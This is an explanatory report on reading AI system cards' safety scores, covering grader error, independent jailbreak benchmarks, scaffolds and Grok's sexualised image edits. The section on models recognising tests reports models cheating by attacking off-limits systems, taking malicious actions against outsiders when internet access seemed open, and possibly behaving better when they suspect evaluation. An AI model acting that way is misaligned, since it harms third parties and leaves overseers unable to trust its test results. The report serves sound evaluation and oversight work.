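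Statistically significant differences can also be due to chance, especially when there are many comparisons. The Images 2.5 tables contain 60 comparisons with Images 2.0, covering three outcomes for two generators, overall and in nine categories. If nothing had changed, about three of the 60 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. OpenAI marks 12 as significant and says it did not adjust for the number of comparisons. One significant result in a single category would be weak evidence of a change, but 12 are too many to dismiss. The 12 do overlap heavily, since a rise in safe images usually means a fall in blocked ones.

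### When the grader is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the grader labels every response correctly. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 responses are unsafe, a true failure rate of 1%.

| Grader | Unsafe responses it catches | Safe responses it flags | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 1.00% |
| Misses 5% of unsafe responses | 95 | 0 | 0.95% |
| Misses half of unsafe responses | 50 | 0 | 0.50% |
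| Misses 5% and flags 2% of safe responses | 95 | 198 | 2.93% |

When failures are rare, a grader that misses a few per cent of them barely changes the score. False alarms distort it far more because there are so many safe responses to flag by mistake. In the last row, two thirds of the reported failures are false alarms. False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If a new model halved the true failure rate to 0.5%, the same grader would report a fall from 2.93% to about 2.47%.

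A grader's misses become serious when a model produces many unsafe outputs and a filter removes most of them. In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, the safeguards missed 27 of the 685 images that the grader labeled unsafe, or 0.87% of all 3,112 images. If the grader overlooked 5% of the unsafe images, there were about 721 in total, and the 36 it overlooked outnumber the 27 reported failures. If the safeguards caught those 36 as reliably as the others, only one or two would reach users. If they missed all 36, unsafe images shown to users would make up 2.0% of all images, more than twice the published figure. The second case is an extreme, but an unsafe image that one AI model misses may well get past another.

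The grader could also have flagged safe images as unsafe. Such false alarms are likely to be concentrated among the 27, which the grader flagged but both safeguards rated safe. People could review all 27 in an afternoon and identify the false alarms among them. To find unsafe images the grader missed, they would also have to check a sample of those it passed.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) measured how often a grader is wrong. People labeled 1,250 text responses for each of four kinds of harm, and GPT-5 then graded the same responses using Microsoft's published definitions. People marked 146 of the resulting 5,000 labels as harmful. GPT-5 missed 76 of those and raised 233 false alarms, so its grades gave a harm rate of 6.1%, compared with 2.9% from the human labels.

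GPT-5 correctly judged whether content was harmful or safe about 94% of the time, but a grader that marked everything safe would have been right 97% of the time. A card that gives only a grader's overall accuracy is therefore little evidence that the grader can detect harm. GPT-5 caught 92% of harmful prompts but only 48% of harmful responses, so good performance on prompts doesn't guarantee good performance on responses. Many of its errors involved educational explanations or alarming words in harmless contexts. A developer's own grader, tuned to the developer's policy, may be much better.

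Graders also make mistakes in judging replies from models that accept sound. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safety method for such models, compared its AI judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones as unsafe. On a test with a true failure rate of 1%, a judge with those error rates would give a measured rate of about 14.5%.

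Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety test that combines sound and pictures, compared the majority vote of five AI judges with that of three people. It measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On whether a response was harmful, kappa was 0.78 between the AI judges and the people, and 0.84 among the people. Human labels also aren't always better than AI labels. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that its grader for factual errors agreed with people 75% of the time, and that when they disagreed, the grader tended to be right about errors the people had missed.

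If a developer knows its grader's error rates, it can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing, where doctors face the same problem with imperfect tests for rare diseases. Let *r* be the reported failure rate, *m* the share of unsafe responses the grader misses and *a* the share of safe responses it flags. The corrected failure rate is

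(*r* − *a*) / (1 − *m* − *a*).

For the Microsoft data, *r* is 6.06%, *m* is 52% and *a* is 4.8%. The formula must return the true failure rate of 2.9% here because the error rates come from the same responses. On new data the developer would have to estimate the error rates, and small mistakes in those estimates would change the result a great deal. An estimated false-alarm rate of 3.8% would give a corrected failure rate of 5.1%, while an estimate of 5.8% would give 0.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that, with a weak grader, the correction can greatly amplify such errors.

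A good correction also takes a lot of human labelling. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a grader that makes one kind of error 30% of the time and the other 10%, it takes about 200 labelled responses to narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. An interval that wide would be useless for a failure rate near 1%. A more accurate grader needs fewer labels, which is another reason the card should include its error rates.

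Jailbreak tests are especially sensitive to false alarms when a model passes only if it withstands every attack. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly flags one response in 1,000. Over 100 attempts, the model would still have a 9.5% chance of failing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that with many attempts, both the model and the grader must perform correctly every time, and that the company expects the results to vary more.

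### From a rate to a number of failures

A small failure rate can mean many failures in a popular product. By September 2023, testers of Be My AI were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day, according to the GPT-4V card. If one in 1,000 had contained a dangerous mistake, such as a misread medicine label, testers would have received 25 such descriptions a day, or about 9,000 a year. This error rate is invented, because OpenAI didn't publish one.

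The same calculation would be wrong for the card's 97.2% refusal rate for illicit advice because, as with the image generators, it also needs the share of requests that resemble the test prompts. Multiplying the 2.8% failure rate by the 25,000 daily requests from blind users gives 700 failures a day, but that assumes every request sought illicit advice. If one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, there would have been two or three such requests a day and about one failure every two weeks.

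That share is hard even to define for difficult test sets. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of OpenAI's challenging conversations, but in only an estimated 0.056% of turns in ordinary traffic. Applying the first figure to ordinary use would overstate the problem by a factor of about 300.

A simulation on ordinary conversations is a better basis for counting violations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the last reply and graded the results automatically. It estimated 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns before any system-level safeguards. As a check, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's actual behavior. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

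This estimate has a major gap for a multimodal model, because OpenAI excluded conversations that used more than text. Grading errors are again a problem, too. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, that alone would produce 10 flags per 100,000, more than the total OpenAI reports. The company says its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It puts more weight on the change between two simulations, which is sensible because the same grading errors affect both. Between those simulations, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and poor responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient 10% threshold for significance and didn't correct for testing several categories.

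### Comparing one card with another

Developers keep changing their tests, often for good reasons. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon drop its standard set of disallowed requests, which had become saturated. It published results on that set alongside results on its harder replacement, Production Benchmarks, which uses conversations with many messages.

A test stops being useful once it is saturated. By the coin-toss arithmetic, a significant result on a paired test needs at least six changed outcomes, so no later model can show a significant improvement over one with fewer than six failures. A model that scores 0.987 has six failures only if the set has about 460 prompts. Near the top of the scale, it also helps to compare failure rates rather than scores. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's resistance to one set of hidden malicious instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.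 That is a gain of less than four percentage points, but the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of what it was.

Whether a test is saturated depends on the model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.987 on self-harm requests with images in April 2026. In the August card, OpenAI's faster default models scored between 0.868 and 0.938 in the same category, so up to 13% of their responses were unsafe. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because most people use the models that way.

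OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards because of such changes. In July 2026, it also merged "harassment" and "hate" into one test and renamed "violence" as "gore", so a drop in the hate score after that date may not reflect any change in how the model handles hate. Different versions of a model can also share a name. The GPT-5.6 Sol that ChatGPT users got in August was a different version from the one that remained in OpenAI's coding tool.

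Comparing scores across system cards can be very misleading when the method has changed. OpenAI estimated GPT-5.5's harassment rate on ordinary traffic at 0.056% in April. In July, after rebuilding its method, it put GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at 0.0086%, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. When it ran both models through the new method, it found no significant change in harassment, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the change in measurement.

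Google avoids this problem by reporting only changes from the previous model, but readers then can't see the absolute score. OpenAI's practice of rerunning older models beside the new one is better because it gives readers both the score and a fair comparison. Older published scores still can't be compared with new ones, because nobody can tell whether a score from 2024 would be higher or lower on the current test.

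The problem is wider than OpenAI. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for AI models, most of them outside safety. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the published reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. Where developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and test, the developers' reports included none of these settings on average, and the outsiders' included about a sixth.

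Only 181 of the groups of results that Reuel and colleagues examined included results from more than one organisation. In 94 of those, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Chance explains some of these gaps, since the threshold doesn't adjust for sample size. But a gap of more than 5% is larger than most improvements developers report from one safety card to the next.

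## Comparing reported scores with independent tests and real use

Each developer tests its own models with its own prompts, so system cards seldom allow a fair comparison between companies. An outside evaluator can give several companies' models the same prompts and grade every reply the same way. In January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues did this for five models that accept images and two that generate them (*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL…*). OpenAI, Google and xAI have since released newer models, so the scores are now more useful for understanding how such comparisons work than for judging which product is safest.

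### Five models and seven sets of pictures

Four of the seven sets contain 4,852 harmful requests that don't use any trick to get around a refusal. The other three contain 8,138 ready-made jailbreaks. One of those three sets, MM-SafetyBench, dates from 2023 and was among the first jailbreak tests built around images.

The table gives each model's safe completion rate as a percentage. Qwen3-VL comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and Doubao 1.8 from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

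| Test set | Prompts | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL | Gemini 3 Pro | Doubao 1.8 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memes (MemeSafetyBench) | 390 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 72.9 | 60.5 | 55.4 |
| Several images at once (MIS) | 510 | 90.2 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 67.1 | 65.1 |
| Wide range of harms (USB-SafeBench) | 3,785 | 92.7 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| Harmless picture with harmless text (SIUO) | 167 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 87.4 |
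| Jailbreaks refined by AI models (VLJailbreakBench) | 2,738 | 98.5 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 41.7 | 45.7 |
| Text jailbreaks paired with images (JailbreakV-28K) | 360 | 98.3 | 86.2 | 74.3 | 55.6 | 76.0 |
| Misleading images (MM-SafetyBench) | 5,040 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 85.3 |

Memes were hard for every model, probably because recognizing the harm often requires cultural knowledge. In another ordinary test, a user prompted Gemini 3 Pro to infer people's caste from their appearance, and it did. OpenAI used to test this kind of ungrounded inference separately.

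GPT-5.2 did better on jailbreaks (97.2% on average) than on ordinary harmful requests (92.1%). This may be because jailbreaks often have conspicuous wording, or because the jailbreak test sets were already public, so a developer could have trained its model on them or on similar attacks. The 97.2% therefore measures resistance to known attacks. Ma and colleagues didn't use attackers that adapt to the model's replies, because creating new images for each attempt was too slow and unstable. They still think it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to resist such attackers, but adaptive attacks worked against it in their own text tests.

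The high scores on SIUO are also surprising. Its image-text pairs are dangerous only in combination, like the rooftop photograph and the sentence about taking the next step. Ma and colleagues conclude that current models handle such pairs comparatively well, but their grader, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, is a text classifier. If it couldn't take the picture into account, it would have classified a cheerful reply to someone standing on the edge of a roof as harmless.

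Alibaba makes both the grader and Qwen3-VL, so the grader may miss the same problems that Qwen3-VL misses. Any advantage this gave Qwen3-VL was not enough to put it first, since GPT-5.2 beat it on six of the seven sets.

Some responses also seem to be missing. Gemini 3 Pro's exact score on JailbreakV-28K is 74.32%, which can't come from 360 responses if each counts once. The largest number of responses below 360 that could produce that score is 331, so at least 29 are unaccounted for. If Google's filters blocked those requests, counting them as safe would raise the score to about 76%.

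### How far the rankings change between text and images

Ma and colleagues also tested the five models on text. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, averaged across test sets except in the column for text attacks, which covers a single test.

| Model | Ordinary requests, text | Ordinary requests, images | Attacks, text | Attacks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 54.3 | 97.2 |
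| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 82.5 | 41.2 | 75.4 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 72.0 | 31.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 83.3 | 33.4 | 78.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 68.0 | 46.4 | 69.0 |

The paper gives Grok's average for image attacks as 68.34%, but its three scores average 69.0%.

On ordinary requests, Qwen3-VL ranks fourth of five models in text but second in images. The difference comes from one test in the text average, BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias on which Qwen3-VL scored 45%. Without BBQ, the five models rank in the same order in text as in images, so Qwen3-VL's higher rank in images doesn't show that Alibaba did unusually well at making it safe with pictures.

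Qwen3-VL's lead over Gemini 3 Pro on ordinary image requests also depends on how the scores are averaged. Ma and colleagues weight each test set equally, so the 167 SIUO prompts count as much as the 3,785 in USB-SafeBench. If every prompt counts equally, Gemini 3 Pro leads by about 81.5% to 80.0%.

The models' ranking changes more under attack. Grok is second in text and fourth in images, and the reverse is true of Qwen3-VL. The text and image attacks differ too much to show whether images cause this change. For the text test, the researchers applied 30 attack methods to each of 100 harmful requests, including some methods that adapt over several messages. The image attacks were all fixed in advance. GPT-5.2's scores of 54.3% in text and 97.2% in images therefore don't show that it is safer when a request includes a picture.

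GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 methods for only 6 of the 100 requests. Independent results also need checking, because the project page by Ma and colleagues gives 82% for the same measure, which contradicts the paper's abstract and tables.

### Two image generators

The study tested two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Each refused about 21% of 315 openly harmful prompts. With refusals counted as safe, the detailed results give a safe rate of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream, while the paper's summary gives 60% and 48%.

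The researchers then attacked both generators with two jailbreak methods. The table shows the results for GenBreak, the more effective method, with 100 prompts in each category.

| Category | Nano Banana Pro: refused | Nano Banana Pro: harmful image | Seedream 4.5: refused | Seedream 4.5: harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2% | 25% | 58% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | 10% | 25% | 57% | 19% |
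| Hate | 43% | 33% | 11% | 84% |

Ma and colleagues judge Nano Banana Pro clearly more robust than Seedream, citing average worst-case safe rates of 54.0% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.7% for Seedream. In this part of the study, however, the safe rate leaves out refusals, so the requests Seedream blocks don't count in its favor. Seedream produced a smaller share of harmful images than Nano Banana Pro on nudity and about the same share on violence, but a much larger share on hate, which puts it behind overall.

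Another AI model, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, gave each picture a toxicity score, and any score above 0.5 counted as harmful. Nano Banana Pro's pictures in the violence category averaged 0.49, so a slightly lower cut-off might have produced a much higher harmful rate.

### When inside and outside scores disagree

xAI's own test of Grok 4.1 found that the model answered 5% of harmful chat requests, according to LLM Stats' *Grok-4.1*. Ma and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast gave unsafe replies to 39% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful text requests. It is tempting to conclude that xAI's figure is wrong, but the tests differ in several ways.

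Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast are different models, so an assessor should compare the outside result with the card for Grok 4.1 Fast before drawing any conclusion about xAI's reporting. Even when the model names match, the tested versions can differ.

xAI used an internal set of single-message prompts, while SORRY-Bench's prompts are public. The language of a prompt can also affect the results. Under one attack in the January study, Grok 4.1 Fast replied safely 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese.

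xAI trained Grok 4.20 to refuse clearly illegal requests without over-refusing sensitive or controversial ones. A public test may apply a different standard and treat legal but unpleasant requests as harmful. For example, Ma and colleagues count it as a failure that GPT-5.2 helped a user find a polite excuse not to pay for a colleague the user had described as fat, though the reply was legal and at most unkind. They also tested the image generators against China's rules for generative AI, which cover political subversion. An image that fails that test may be acceptable under an American company's policy.

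In the text attacks, the grader, Qwen3Guard, classified 80.8% of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it classified at least 26.5% as both refusals and unsafe. GPT-5.2 may have refused and then given harmful details, or the grader may have marked harmless explanations accompanying the refusals as unsafe. OpenAI's grader could easily have judged many of these replies differently.

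In one example, GPT-5.2 analysed a picture of an email and listed the psychological tactics typical of phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). The researchers present this as a safety failure, but someone who had received the email might need that analysis to avoid being cheated.

Ma and colleagues warn that their study does not cover platform-specific protections, so a consumer app may be safer than their scores suggest. But missing safeguards can't explain every gap. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 without system-level safeguards, as it did with Astra, then adding them to the outside test should have improved the outside score, not worsened it.

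These causes can add up to a large difference without any mistake by the developer. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-5.2 on attack planning in its image test, while the model averaged 92.1% on Ma and colleagues' ordinary image requests. If GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to only 1% of those requests, a grader that caught every unsafe reply but wrongly flagged 7% of the safe ones would produce a score of about 92%. A 7% false-alarm rate is plausible, since AI graders in other studies had rates of 4.8% and 13.7%.

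A gap between a card's reported score and an independent test result contradicts the card if the independent tester used the same model version, made requests that the card's claim covers, and applied the developer's policy correctly. Otherwise, the gap shows only that the reported score does not extend to the independent test. This is still useful, because a user's requests may resemble the independent tester's prompts more than the developer's.

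Comparing models within one outside study is more reliable than comparing the study's scores with those in system cards. On VLJailbreakBench, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses 98.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 61.6%. A grader that was too strict would have lowered both scores, and it could have created most of the gap only if it treated the two models' styles very differently.

A finding is also more credible when outside evaluators agree. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, reports that this model was less safe than others Microsoft had evaluated and offers in the same way. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the models it offers, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The page covers only the non-reasoning variant, but the finding is consistent with Grok's low scores in the January study.

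### What the surrounding software changes

Developers often build a model into software, called a scaffold, that splits up its tasks, lets it use tools or has a second copy check its work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how adding a scaffold affects safety scores. The study covers six models and four tests, which measure social bias, truthfulness, judgement about when to refuse, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

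| Setup | What the software does | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Sends the question straight to the model | 75.9% |
| ReAct | Lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | Has a second copy of the model criticise the answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question, has the model answer the parts separately and combines the answers | 68.6% |

Two of the three scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), but much of the drop may come from the way the test works. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the software usually dropped the options when it split a question up, so the model often had to work on a different kind of question from the one intended. In a sample, the options appeared in no more than 4% of the calls at any position in the sequence.

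Question format can change a score considerably. On matched questions about sycophancy, models gave acceptable answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. On the bias test, the scores were 94.3% and 99.2%, respectively. Gringras cautions that the two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gaps don't prove that the models behaved more safely in one format.

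Some changes under map-reduce can't come from lost answer options, because they also appear on open-ended requests, which have no options. Meta's Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe open-ended requests when it received them directly and 83.2% with map-reduce. The average also combines opposite effects, since map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that puts a model into such software has to test that combination.

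Gringras also scored some results twice, with an AI judge and with a program that looked for words typical of refusals. Using the program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, one measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell by 14.2 points when scored by the program but rose by 3.6 when scored by the judge.

One weakness of the study is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. With Opus excluded from the results, the map-reduce effect shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear.

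The four benchmarks use only text questions, so the study doesn't measure how scaffolds affect safety with images. However, the lost answer options suggest a risk worth testing. If a scaffold passes a written summary of a photograph to the next step, that step won't have any details the summary leaves out. For example, the summary might describe the rooftop photograph only as "a view over a city at sunset".

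### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. If it behaves better, its score will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can search this text for signs that the model detected a possible test.

For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks and let the new model take the last turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, at 41.1% of samples on one high reasoning setting and 50.6% on the maximum. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

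OpenAI checked whether this awareness explained Astra's improvement on the coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the better result. The check can't detect suspicion that a model keeps out of its written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor.

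Two hacking exercises in the card show how much a model's behavior can depend on the test setting. In OpenAI's test, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on extremely difficult problems and could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 samples, such as trying to slip harmful code into someone else's software project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500.

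OpenAI revised this part of the card six days after publishing it. The company now warns in the change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It added that a rate of zero in its own exercise is limited evidence about other tasks.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered that the British exercise might be a simulation and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody could be hurt, the 60 cases would be weaker evidence of real-world danger. The institute doesn't yet know how much that belief influenced Astra's actions.

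None of these exercises tested harmful requests with images, but models can recognize image tests too. A model may have seen a public benchmark's pictures during training, or it may have learned to associate harmful sentences in neat type on a blank background with researchers. Testers could check for this by making the same request with an ordinary, slightly blurred phone photograph and comparing the results.

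### Grok's picture edits

On December 29, 2025, the social network X added a feature for editing photographs with xAI's Grok. People used it to show strangers undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. That suggests a total of about three million. The nonprofit also estimated that 23,000 images sexualised children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized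 images*. Each sampled image represents about 230, so this estimate is based on around 100 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The New York Times (2026) gave a lower figure, conservatively estimating that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The nonprofit's count also included men and children. A third group, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The shares differ because the groups counted different things, which is also why safety graders disagree. None of these percentages measures how many people had consented to the pictures, but even the lowest count is too large to dismiss as a few unusual cases.

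xAI had published a card for Grok 4.1 six weeks before the feature launched. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025), the company describes a refusal test made up of single-turn requests that violate its safety policy. A good score on such a test supports a claim about edited photographs only if the prompts include photographs to edit, because the same instruction can be harmless for one picture and abusive for another.

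The card also lists input filters that reject requests involving child sexual abuse material. Either those filters didn't cover the feature on X, or they missed a great many requests. A reader of the card in November could not safely have assumed that the filters would protect people in every product that uses Grok.

Outside testers looked at more of the product, including age checks, which a refusal test of the model can't assess. *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, reports that Grok's website didn't check ages and that the app relied on the ages users entered. It also reports that Grok produced harmful content with "Kids Mode" on.

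After the January 14 restrictions on X, the separate Grok app still undressed real people, according to Engadget. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting explicit AI-generated content. Meanwhile, xAI's April card for Grok 4.20 reused the Grok 4 card's refusal test for the underlying model.

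Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). This duty applies to product changes, whereas a system card usually follows the release of a model. The difference matters because a new feature, such as Grok's editing button, can create a serious risk without a new model. The European Union has since gone further and banned AI tools that undress people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that the ban took effect in early December 2026 and asks whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

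## Checking a developer's claims from outside

When an outside test disagrees with a system card, the outsider has usually used different prompts and a different grader, so the disagreement can have many causes. Repeating the developer's own test would be a cleaner check, but an outsider would need the prompts, the grader, the policy text used for grading, the same model version and the same safeguard settings.

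### What an outsider can repeat

The table applies this list to one result from each of three cards. The contents list of Anthropic's September card has no heading for harmful requests with images, so the table uses the card's virology test, in which most questions need a picture.

| Needed to repeat the test | GPT-6 Astra: harmful requests with images | Gemini 3.1 Pro: image-to-text safety | Claude Mythos 5.1: virology questions |
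|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No: brief description only | No: brief description only | Partly: SecureBio has the questions and runs them on other companies' models |
| Grader | No | No: automated, but not identified | Yes: each question has fixed correct answers |
| Policy text | Partly: public usage policies, no grading rules | Partly: policy areas, no grading rules | Not needed |
| Model version | Partly: named model, but scores for older models may come from later versions of them | Partly: both models named, but only the difference between their scores | Partly: some scores come from an earlier version, and it is unclear which |
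| Safeguard settings | Partly: stated for the main text tests, not repeated for images | Not stated with the score | Partly: much of the biology testing used a version without refusals, which the public can't get |

The virology test comes closest to allowing an outside check because the questions came from SecureBio, which has itself run them on GPT-5.5. Anthropic's scores are therefore not the only evidence of how well leading models do on this test. A developer that uses a test run by someone else can keep the prompts secret and still let a third party check the result.

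Safeguard settings are the hardest to match. OpenAI ran Astra's main harmful-request tests without system-level safeguards. The public can't switch those safeguards off, so even someone with every prompt would be testing a different system. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that most system cards also leave out the controls around the model, such as access checks, record keeping and limits on how many requests a user can send. Request limits affect image safety because a user who can repeat a prompt fifty times has a better chance of getting an unsafe picture.

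The card can also change. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI revised the Astra card's section on how the model reasons about being graded, rewarded or monitored and, to reduce confusion, removed a plot comparing metrics. The change log records the removal, but readers need an earlier copy to see the plot. An assessor should save a dated copy of any card before relying on it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remove some of these obstacles. An outsider can keep the exact version and run it without the developer's filters, but may still not have the developer's test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. All but two had a model card, and about three quarters had safety-specific fields. Many safety sections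 contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't explain how the model was tested.

### The case against relying on self-reports

A developer chooses the tests, the score that counts as a problem and the results to publish, and it has money and reputation at stake in all three. It can give a misleading picture without falsifying anything, by leaving out a subject on which the model does badly.

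Comparative studies have found gaps consistent with this worry. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting is weak in areas where bad results could damage their reputation or attract regulators. Privacy was one of several subjects that scored near zero. Developers had reported regularly on some subjects in earlier years and then largely stopped, so they evidently knew how to do it. OpenAI likewise used to publish results regularly from tests on identifying people in photographs, then largely stopped.

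Concealment is only one possible explanation. People interviewed for the study also mentioned a lack of meaningful tests and of staff to run them. Those are real obstacles for a small company, but they are a less convincing explanation when a company has already run a test and published the scores.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 model cards. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. These figures count only whether a category is present and don't measure the quality of the tests. Market pressure doesn't seem to fix the problem, since Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's download count and how thoroughly its card covered safety and governance.

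Outsiders can see a missing test more easily than a developer's choice of threshold. Zvi criticises the unclear biology threshold for Mythos 5.2 and also disputes Anthropic's judgement on a separate threshold, for speeding up AI research. On the second, he could cite an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. The estimate gives both sides a figure to discuss, but it doesn't settle the dispute because it concerned a different internal model, though one Zvi considers close in ability.

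A developer can also publish a conclusion without the figures behind it. In the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that its monitor for biological misuse performs about as well on images as a similar monitor does on text. OpenAI measured recall, the share of dangerous images the monitor catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. It publishes neither figure, so a reader can't tell whether the monitor misses one dangerous image in a hundred or one in three.

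Developers also increasingly use their own models as graders. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objected that most of that model's system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude. Automated grading is often the only practical way to label thousands of responses, but a grader may miss the same problems as the model it is grading, so human-checked error rates matter more.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic. It accepts that a developer could understate risks if nobody can check its reports, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because published safety frameworks create a written record that regulators can use if a claim later turns out to be false or incomplete. This argument is persuasive about outright lies but less so about omissions, because an unfavourable result that nobody outside the company has seen is unlikely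 to come to light.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but two weeks later it still had not published a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, in Fortune) described the omission as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings.

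Google and other companies agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023 Google also committed to follow a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting on what advanced systems can and can't do. It made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

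Google first told Fortune on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, it had not published one. Google didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, although it had promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders took part in its risk assessments.

Users need safety information when they start using a model, and a promise to publish it at some unspecified time gives them nothing to check. In Google's defense, the White House pledge, as Fortune describes it, sets no deadline, and Google may well have done all the testing it claimed. OpenAI had also published a card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

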